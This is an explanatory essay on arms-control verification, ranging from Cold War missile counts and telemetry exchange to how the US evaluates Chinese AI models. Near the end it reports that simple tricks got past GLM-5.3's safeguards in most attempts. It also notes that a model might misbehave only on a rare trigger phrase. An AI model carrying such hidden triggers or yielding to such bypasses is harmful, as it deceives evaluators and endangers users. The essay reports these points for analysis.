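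Analysts can also make the opposite mistake with this kind of equipment. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. After the invasion, inspectors with free access to the country found neither.

### The Chinese missile silos found in 2021

In the summer of 2021, American researchers outside government found three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern China, none of which China had announced. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute identified the first, a field of about 120 silos near Yumen, in commercial satellite images. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found a second near Hami that July. A newspaper reported the third, in Inner Mongolia, in August. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) cites that report as evidence of a major Chinese nuclear build-up.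 The three fields have about 320 silos in total, whereas China previously had roughly 20 in service.

The least accurate estimate was the Pentagon's 2020 forecast of China's nuclear stockpile. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double over the next decade. In November 2021 it raised the forecast to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. China's stockpile has since more than doubled, years before the end of the forecast period.

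It is less clear that American satellites missed anything. After the discovery of the second field, Strategic Command said publicly that it had been warning about the growing threat all along. Its analysts had probably seen the construction before the public did. A silo field would be hard to overlook for long, because it covers hundreds of square kilometres, with silos a few kilometres apart in a rough grid. The builders put large domes over many of the holes, which hid the work inside but made the pattern easier to spot.

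The number of silos in the three fields is hardly in dispute, but satellites still can't show how many hold missiles. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them, so the number of missiles could be anything from a little over 100 to about 320. Washington would learn much more from a Chinese declaration of how many silos are loaded than from one of how many exist.

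### Nuclear tests and the signal from June 2020

American agencies have misread seismic signals even from large explosions. In 1987 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" breach of a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT). Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalls that six agencies had split evenly. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office thought a violation was probable, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not.

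The dispute was about how much the rock at a test site affects the seismic signal. An explosion at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk produced a stronger distant signal than an equal explosion in Nevada, so analysts who estimated Soviet yields from Nevada data had to apply a correction. Seismologists commonly relate the magnitude *m* to the explosive yield *Y* by the formula *m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *a* depends on the site. If the correction is too small by 0.3 magnitude units, the estimated yield is too large by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 375. Hafemeister says the correction used in 1987 was much too small. American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet site itself in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge that the Soviets had broken the limit in 1990.

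A more recent accusation is still unresolved. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and that it used *decoupling*, in which a large underground cavity muffles the explosion. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had picked up the signal from Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles away. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

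The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation in Vienna, had first said that its network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a fuller statement on 17 February, it said the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were "far below that level", so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence.

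The published locations don't fit Yeaw's account well. He described a single explosion at Lop Nur, but the two locations in the statement are about 59 kilometres apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. However, seismologists can't locate such weak signals precisely. Seismologist Ben Dando told NPR that a single station had recorded the signal and that it could still be natural. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," he said in the version published by Connecticut Public (2026).

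CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence in satellite pictures for or against a test. Its researchers also searched geological databases, where the only notable event on the day of the alleged test was a magnitude 4.1 tremor about 200 kilometres from the site, which they thought was probably unrelated.

The magnitude alone leaves the size of any explosion very uncertain. With *a* set to 4.45, a value often used for hard rock at the Soviet site when yields are in kilotons, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to roughly five tonnes. But a suitable cavity might make the yield appear 70 times smaller, so the true yield could be nearly 400 tonnes. The formula is also uncertain for events this small, and it assumes that there was an explosion.

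China denied the accusation. Its last official test was in 1996, and it has signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes. On 11 February its foreign ministry urged the United States to renew the five main nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium on testing. DiNanno had brought up President Trump's announcement about nuclear testing immediately before accusing China, so Beijing had some reason to suspect that Washington wanted to justify tests of its own. The United States may have stronger evidence that it hasn't released, but there is no later public evidence good enough to check the estimate against. An inspection under the treaty might supply some, but the treaty is still not in force.

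### Which things analysts counted well

Across these cases, American analysts did well with large objects that stayed in one place outdoors, such as the Soviet launchers of the 1970s and the Chinese silos. They did badly with missiles in storage, work inside ordinary-looking buildings and equipment with a civilian use. Estimates of how well weapons performed were also unreliable, even when everyone agreed on the number of weapons.

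Analysts counted deployed SS-20s almost as well as fixed launchers, even though the missiles were mobile, because each regiment returned to a distinctive base. They were much less certain about SS-20s in storage. Other mobile missiles may also have been harder to count. SS-23 launchers were apparently undercounted, even though they were too large to hide in an ordinary garage.

The argument that the better-informed side learns little from disclosure is therefore much stronger for some declarations than for others. In the launcher example, A might be right 90% of the time about silos but only 60% about stored missiles, and would then have as much to learn about stored missiles as B. The 1987 declaration was useful to Washington for this reason. It added little to the count of deployed SS-20s, but it revealed hundreds of stored missiles that American officials had not expected and gave the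 agencies a number to test in their dispute over stored missiles.

### The misses nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because an error enters the record only if someone discovers it. It took a treaty, several defectors, an announcement by East Germany and the collapse of the Soviet state to reveal the errors described here. China has had no comparable collapse and has never declared its nuclear forces, so American mistakes about China are less likely to have been discovered. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged such gaps in a declassified assessment from around 1988, which counted 62 Chinese launchers for three types of missile but called it "highly probable" that the United States had not identified every Chinese deployment.

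The sample may also make intelligence look worse than it was. Agencies keep many of their successes secret to protect their methods, while disputes like the one over the SS-20 end up in the newspapers. Overestimates can also survive for a long time, because proving that a hidden stock doesn't exist is very hard.

A second source can give some idea of how much the first one missed. Suppose satellites have found 40 weapons sites, and a defector names 20, of which 10 are already on the satellite list. If the defector's 20 are a fair sample of all the sites, satellites have found about half of them, so there should be about 80 in total, with 30 on neither list. But defectors know most about the places where they worked, so their lists may not be fair samples. Pasechnik and Alibek both came from Biopreparat and could say much less about the laboratories run directly by the Soviet military, which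 Russia has never opened to foreign inspectors.

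## When disclosure makes a rival's intelligence more powerful

In most of the examples so far, a declaration provides the same information as a satellite picture, so the side with better satellites needs the declaration less. Other disclosures complement what satellites and antennas collect, so they help only a side that already has good intelligence. If two rivals exchange information of this kind, the better-informed side can gain more.

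### Swapping keys instead of numbers

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each testing a new missile that carries either three warheads or ten. Neither knows how many the other's missile carries, and each would guess wrong half the time. During each test, the missile radios coded measurements to the ground. A has antennas that record B's signals, but B cannot pick up A's. A's recordings are useless without the key to the code, but with it A's analysts would get the number of warheads right 90% of the time.

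If the two sides swap keys, A's chance of error falls from 50% to 10%. B gets the key to signals it never recorded, so B still has to guess.

| | Chance of error without the key | Chance of error with the key |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas | 50% | 50% |
| Antennas | 50% | 10% |

Neither the antennas nor the key reduces A's error alone, but together they reduce it by 40 percentage points. In the launcher example, a truthful declaration reduced error by 40 points for the side with poor intelligence and only 10 for the side with good intelligence. Which of the two states gains more therefore depends on what they agree to exchange. If A and B truthfully told each other how many warheads the missiles carried, both would have zero error and A's antennas would no longer matter.

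### The dispute over Soviet telemetry

The coded measurements are a simplified version of missile telemetry, which American analysts intercepted to follow improvements in Soviet weapons. The draft of the 1979 SALT II treaty restricted some of those improvements. According to a *Boston Globe* report in the CIA's files, the Carter administration considered asking for a ban on coding any data from missile tests.

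The United States settled for a narrower rule in SALT II, which prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification of the treaty. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, a general who opposed the treaty calls this a "Catch 22" because Moscow promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, but would not accept provisions covering what Washington wanted to know. The Americans also could hardly prove that a coded signal contained relevant measurements without first decoding it.

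Soviet encryption reportedly increased sharply around 1981. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press report also in the CIA's files, quotes the "subjective view" of Earle, the last head of the American negotiating team, that Moscow encrypted more once Washington made clear it would not ratify SALT II. The Reagan administration called the encryption "deliberate impeding" of verification and said it was heaviest on the SS-25, while Moscow insisted it was within the rules. Reagan cited encryption among the violations when he abandoned SALT II in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

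The encryption would have made no difference to a country without antennas near the Soviet test ranges. It hurt the United States because the United States had spent heavily on listening. But even unencrypted signals did not guarantee a quick answer. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critic's paper, says that the Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in early 1973 and that American analysts took until early 1975 to estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to question Moscow about it. That was before the large-scale encryption and before the United States lost its listening posts in Iran.

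### The exchange of tapes

The 1991 START treaty replaced the argument about encryption with an exchange of telemetry. After each test flight of a long-range missile, the side that launched it gave the other side tapes of all the telemetry the missile had broadcast. It also provided "interpretive data", which FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* describes. Telemetry is a stream of bits grouped into words, which are grouped into frames. The interpretive data showed how many bits made a word, where in the frame each measurement was, and how to convert certain numbers into physical values. With this information, analysts could work out the missile's acceleration, which helped them estimate its throw-weight and count the warheads it released.

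The tapes and the interpretive data were both originally due 50 days after the flight. An amended text from FAS gives 65 days for the interpretive data. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*, the two countries also had to supply each other with playback equipment. The US National Security Agency used three Russian telemetry processing units to process the Russian tapes, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

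The interpretive data corresponds to the key in the example, and the tape replaces the antennas. A country that had never intercepted a signal could receive both through diplomatic channels. START therefore removed much of the advantage that a ban on encryption alone would have given the side with better antennas.

A side with antennas kept some of its advantage because it could compare the tapes with its own recordings. This mattered most for measurements a warhead stored on board during re-entry, when hot gas around it blocks radio signals. START required the testing side, where possible, to broadcast some of these measurements afterwards. FAS explains that such broadcasts helped the monitoring side verify that the tapes were authentic.

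New START, which followed in 2011, required a smaller exchange of telemetry. It covered an agreed number of launches and, according to the treaty annex published by the US Department of Defense, excluded data from the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads. A critic in The Daily Signal complained that Russia could share telemetry only from ageing missiles and encrypt its other tests. The complaint was reasonable, because the United States had good antennas and had lost the chance to read telemetry from the encrypted tests. However, New START did not limit throw-weight, so the United States had less need of telemetry to verify it. Inside Defense reported that Washington stopped providing its own telemetry in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

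In May 2025 The Diplomat's *Telemetry Exchange Could Anchor China-US Strategic Stability Dialogues* proposed a similar exchange between Washington and Beijing. It would put no limits on Chinese forces, which removes one of China's usual objections. China could also use it to show that its missiles work and that it could therefore retaliate after an attack. The United States already has experience with such exchanges, and this one might lead the two countries to notify each other of missile launches. The article traces telemetry exchange to the SALT talks, but it began with START, and SALT II only restricted the encryption of telemetry.

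Exchanging telemetry would be "non-intrusive", as the article says, in that no inspectors would visit, but its effect would depend on what the two sides handed over. If China supplied a guide to its telemetry formats, American analysts could perhaps use it to reread recordings of earlier tests that China had never agreed to share. China would get the same benefit only if it had recorded American tests as thoroughly. The exchange would be more even if each side shared only tapes of a few chosen flights, with interpretive data that applied only to those flights. An exchange on the New START model would reveal less about accuracy than the article suggests, because it would leave out data from the re-entry vehicles.

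### The value of being able to check

A declaration can also make satellites more useful without explaining anything they have recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives the example of a treaty that confines weapons to specified places. Without such a treaty, a photograph of a rival's launcher in a forest shows only that the launcher is there. Under the treaty, the same photograph is evidence of a violation if the forest isn't on the rival's list of declared bases. A side with few satellites receives the same list but is much less likely to get the photograph.

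A state may also declare its weapons more honestly if its rival can check. Suppose a state gains 1 if it lies about its launchers without being caught, but loses 3 if its rival finds one in an undeclared place. Lying is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. A's satellites would find a hidden launcher 90% of the time and B's only 10% of the time, so B tells the truth and A has an incentive to lie.

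In the launcher example, if A always declared the smaller force, A would gain 10 points from the exchange and B would gain none, even though B had four times as much to learn.

This depends on A being willing to lie and on B having no other way to find out. If A is an open society, B may be able to check the declaration without satellites and so gain the full 40 points. Inspections can also help B, since an inspector can count missiles without a satellite. In the first 11 months of New START, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Even so, the Congressional Research Service says both countries collected most of the information they needed for verification with their own national technical means (NTM).

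### Coe and Vaynman's model

Admitting inspectors can also help a rival plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this trade-off between transparency and security to explain why states so often pay for arms races that an agreement would have prevented. In each period of the model, two states, A and B, bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in total. Only B can arm, and A tries to monitor it.

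1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly step against it, such as an attack or a military build-up, which ends the game.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it may try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is immediately obvious to A and improves B's position permanently.
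4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B is open to monitoring. There are no false alarms.

If B opens up, it may improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen its own. Without a deal, B therefore stays closed and tries to arm, because A would use what it saw to attack more effectively or to drive a harder bargain. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B isn't staying closed to conceal its arming, since A knows that B will try to arm.

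In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms. The first condition for a deal is about detection. B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here δ is how much a state values the next period relative to the present one, *S* is the total benefit of the deal to both sides, and *G* is what B gains by arming successfully instead of being punished. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

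For example, let δ be almost 1, *S* be 10, *G* be 50 and *k* be 1. If an attempt to arm succeeds 10% of the time, A needs to detect at least a third of the failed attempts. If B's engineers are better and succeed 20% of the time, A needs to detect about 88% of them, with the other numbers unchanged. When A's own satellites and spies are good enough, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise B must open up, and the deal has to meet a second condition, about security:

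δ*E* + *F* ≤ *T*

*E* is what A could expect from a conflict if it used what monitoring had revealed. *F* is what B could expect from ending the monitoring and then trying to arm, and *T* is the total value of the disputed issues in all later periods. If *T* is 100, δ is almost 1, *E* is 55 and *F* is 40, the two sides together need 95, so A can find terms that both prefer to breaking the deal. If more intrusive inspections raise *E* to 65, they need 105, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

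The first condition sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can work. Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, if monitoring gave A no military advantage, there would be no maximum and the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately detect an attempt to arm, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

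### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is a striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to that office because it hid the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

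Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one "from one source or another". Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of military supplies, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

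The Cold War superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections. Washington first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have such access to American factories. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections, and a sensor at the missile plant could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

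Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of these rivalries, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Iraq also fits the model less well than the result suggests. In the model, both sides know what inspections would do to B's security, but American leaders were mostly unaware of how dangerous Saddam thought inspections were. If they had understood his motives better, they might have interpreted his behaviour differently, even with the same inspections.

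The limits can also shift when leaders change their minds. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the Soviet leadership became less worried about secrecy in the mid-1980s, and that Soviet encryption under SALT II did not prevent the 1987 INF Treaty or START. This makes the trade-off harder to measure in advance. If researchers judge the trade-off mild mainly because the two sides signed, they can't use its mildness to explain why they signed.

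### Applying the model to unequal satellites

Now suppose that either side could arm and that A has much better NTM than B. The following example applies Coe and Vaynman's two conditions using invented numbers, and assumes that monitoring simply adds to what satellites detect. Each side needs a 70% chance of catching the other.

| | A watching B | B watching A |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed | 70% | 70% |
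| Detection with own satellites and signals | 60% | 30% |
| Extra detection needed from the rival's disclosures | 10 points | 40 points |
| Most the rival can safely provide | 20 points | 30 points |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

A's satellites reduce how much B has to disclose, but B still needs to learn just as much about A. The deal fails because A can't safely show B enough, even though A has the better intelligence. If B's satellites improved to 40%, a deal would become possible. A might therefore benefit if B could see it better, as long as B couldn't use the same satellites to attack.

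Equal disclosure would not solve this. If each side provided 20 points, A would know more than it needed and B would still be 20 points short. An agreement that gave both sides the same confidence would require A to disclose four times as much as B. American critics would probably object that this was unfair, much as they objected to Open Skies.

The example is less favourable to B if disclosure and intelligence are complements. If A can combine B's disclosures with years of satellite images and recordings, each fact may give A more usable information than B intended. That could reduce what B can safely provide from 20 points to 5, which is less than A needs. Better NTM can make a deal easier by reducing what A needs to ask, or harder by making it riskier for B to answer. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

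### Technologies that are hard to limit

What inspectors reveal also depends on the technology they inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies military technologies by two variables. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, based on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs more monitoring to detect a violation. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors may learn about many things the agreement doesn't cover.

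Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies, some of which they divided into periods, which made 29 episodes.

| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Episodes | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Both |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Three |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | All, though three were only on defeated countries |
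| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | One, without verification |

Some technologies fall into what researchers call the "dead zone", where outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses and inspections would reveal too much about a country's other forces. In the late 1970s, Washington and Moscow tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that cooperative measures could reveal too much about American space systems. Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart from outside, but they are few and isolated, so a country can admit inspectors without revealing much about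 the rest of its forces.

The study offers a second explanation for the success of 1972. In the early 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were larger and used separate launch sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this mattered independently of better satellites. If they are right, a state can make its rival's NTM more effective by building weapons that look different from its other hardware, without disclosing any information.

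They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. Some of these ratings are generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because states made no agreement to limit them, but states may not have wanted one. Where they place technologies is also debatable. Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 have the same ratings: hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and widely used by civilians. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemical technology belonged there too, the dead zone would include an agreement with intrusive inspections.

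This matters for AI, which Vaynman and Volpe expect to fall in the dead zone. They argue that a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one except in its code, and that a state will not let a rival examine the code because the same methods may run other weapons and commercial products. But AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied, and they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as many military uses of AI do. Their conclusion about AI is therefore a forecast by analogy, and the five cases in the dead zone are little evidence for calling the obstacles "insurmountable".

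They suggest that states should try to regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess. A state could then watch for the effects of an action and have less need to inspect software. They acknowledge that it could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

### Vaynman's remedies

The monitoring method can also change how much an inspection gives away. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that it helps if the two sides can agree on what a tool collects and prove that it collects nothing else. A fixed camera meets this standard fairly well, because both sides can check its resolution and where it points. A human inspector is harder to control, because inspectors remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes.

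AI does badly by this standard when states use it for monitoring. A rival might use AI to combine a small detail from an inspection with many other sources, so the host can no longer tell which details it needs to hide. The monitoring state could try to reassure the host by revealing how its software works, but that might expose other military systems that use similar software. AI can also produce false images or help a state disguise weapons from image-recognition programs. Vaynman concludes that AI would make agreements less likely overall, even though it would help states analyse their own satellite pictures.

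She recommends relying more on tools that everyone can use, such as commercial satellites. A country gives up little by declaring a base that anyone can see in commercial pictures, and a government can publish such pictures as safely as Open Skies images. This would make unequal NTM less important, but only for things visible to satellites. A state could also plan its activities to evade sensors whose limits it knew, as with the test-ban network.

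Another proposal is for rivals to develop monitoring tools together, so that each knows what the equipment can do. The United States and the Soviet Union did this during the Cold War, and their joint experiments changed both sides' views of what instruments could reveal about nuclear tests. Building an AI monitoring tool together would be riskier, since each side's engineers might learn techniques they could use elsewhere.

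Vaynman also wants research into ways for a state to prove that it is complying without revealing anything else. Nuclear warhead researchers, for instance, have worked on methods to confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their design. Such methods would help a state reassure its rival, but a cheating state could still supply false records, so the rival would need an independent way to check them.

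Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside organisation could inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying. But both states would have to trust it to report violations and keep their secrets, and Iraq's experience with UN inspectors gives a weaker state good reason to hesitate. Vaynman suspects negotiators may keep using ordinary cameras and human inspectors. These are not especially good at detecting violations, but both sides know roughly how much these methods can reveal.

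## What the United States can already see of Chinese AI

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be one of the hardest technologies to monitor, because a military system and a civilian one may differ only in their code. But besides using satellites, American analysts can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models, and they can read public notices in which the PLA asks companies to build AI systems for it. The value to the United States of a Chinese declaration about AI depends on how much it has already learned in these ways, and it has learned a good deal more about civilian models than about military systems.

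### Data centres seen from above

Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, the biggest of which draw as much electricity as a small city. Optical satellites can photograph the construction of these sites and their substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so infrared images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates the power of large data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

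The electricity a site uses is only a rough guide to its computing power. Suppose analysts estimate that a Chinese site draws 100 megawatts. If each AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, the site could run about 50,000 to 71,000 chips. But some chips do several times as much work per watt as others, so analysts would be much less sure of the site's computing power than of its chip count. And if the site stores videos or handles payments, it may have no AI chips, though the building and its substation could look much the same.

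Satellites reveal even less about what the chips are doing. The same hall could be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or analyse sonar recordings for the navy. A large training run can make a site's electricity demand swing sharply. A meter on the power line could record these swings, but a satellite passing over a few times a day could not.

Documents sometimes provide details that satellite pictures miss. In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. The figure came from investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Satellite pictures could have confirmed that the buildings existed, but probably not which chips were going into them. The documents didn't prove that the chips arrived.

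Researchers who study how states might verify an AI agreement mostly look for methods that work inside AI facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six such methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Satellites are not among the six. Most of these methods would need the host country's cooperation, and engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

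A military unit also may not need a large data centre. A room of servers could be enough to run an existing model on the unit's own network, and satellites are unlikely to identify such a room.

### Testing Chinese models directly

China's civilian models are far easier to study. Many of the best are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and test the model without the developer's help.

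The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks later. American analysts had needed about two years to work out the size and throw-weight of the Soviet SS-19 missile from intercepted signals.

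CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure they had set the model up correctly. Then they compared it with American models, including two from Anthropic.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
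| Fixing problems in real software (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models on science questions but was well behind on the harder programming and hacking tasks. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. A private test is more reliable here because its questions can't have leaked into a model's training data. The American government could therefore correct a Chinese company's description of its own product without an inspection or an agreement.

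Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models, whose weights are secret, by four to seven months in hacking, depending on the kind of task.

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. On 17 September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic researchers then published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found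 that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in calling it careless, but anyone who doubts the figures can download GLM-5.3 and check them, which is rarely possible with claims about a rival's weapons.

Testers can sometimes begin evaluating a model before its weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. The UK and US governments published their findings before the weights were released.

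### What the weights leave out

A model's weights don't reveal which chips or data its developer used. For that, outsiders rely on the technical reports that Chinese companies often publish, which they can check only in part. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in about 2.66 million chip-hours. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in a training run at

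6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, so the training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Spread over 2.66 million chip-hours, that comes to roughly 340 trillion calculations per second for each chip, well within what the chips DeepSeek named can do.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but they could still be false. Anyone can confirm the 37 billion figure from the published model, but the token count and chip-hours come only from the company. The figures also exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so they don't show its total computing power.

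Testers also can't examine a model that a company hasn't released, and they may miss things in the models they can examine. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with another committee that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model might behave badly only when a prompt contains a rare phrase that no tester thought to try.

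### China's draft export controls

Americans can test Chinese models this closely only because Chinese companies publish them, and Beijing may make that harder. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

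The United States would keep the weights it already has, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The effect on future models depends on how readily officials grant the simplified licences. If officials refused licences for the best new models, American testers could still use those models through the developers' own services, but they would learn less. The developer could change the model between tests or supply a different version. It would also receive the test questions, and once it had read them, the test would not stay private for long. CAISI avoided Z.ai's own service when it tested GLM-5.2 and warned that tests run through it might give different results.

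Beijing has reasons to keep its models available abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which is hard to achieve with models that foreigners can't download. But the committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, the United States would first lose access to the newest models, which are the ones it most wants to test.

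### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's published requests for proposals, in which a unit describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests published between January 2023 and December 2024.

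They used a list of keywords and an OpenAI language model with fixed instructions to find the AI-related requests in a larger set of procurement documents. Their definition was broad, including autonomous vehicles, specialised chips and data labelling but excluding medical systems. The language model also translated the requests into English, and the researchers checked some of its translations and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests about robots, vehicles and satellites for later studies.

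| Purpose | Examples of what PLA units requested |
|---|---|
| Command | Forecasts of unrest and political tension from news and social media; control of more than 80 airborne systems at once, over more than 200 miles |
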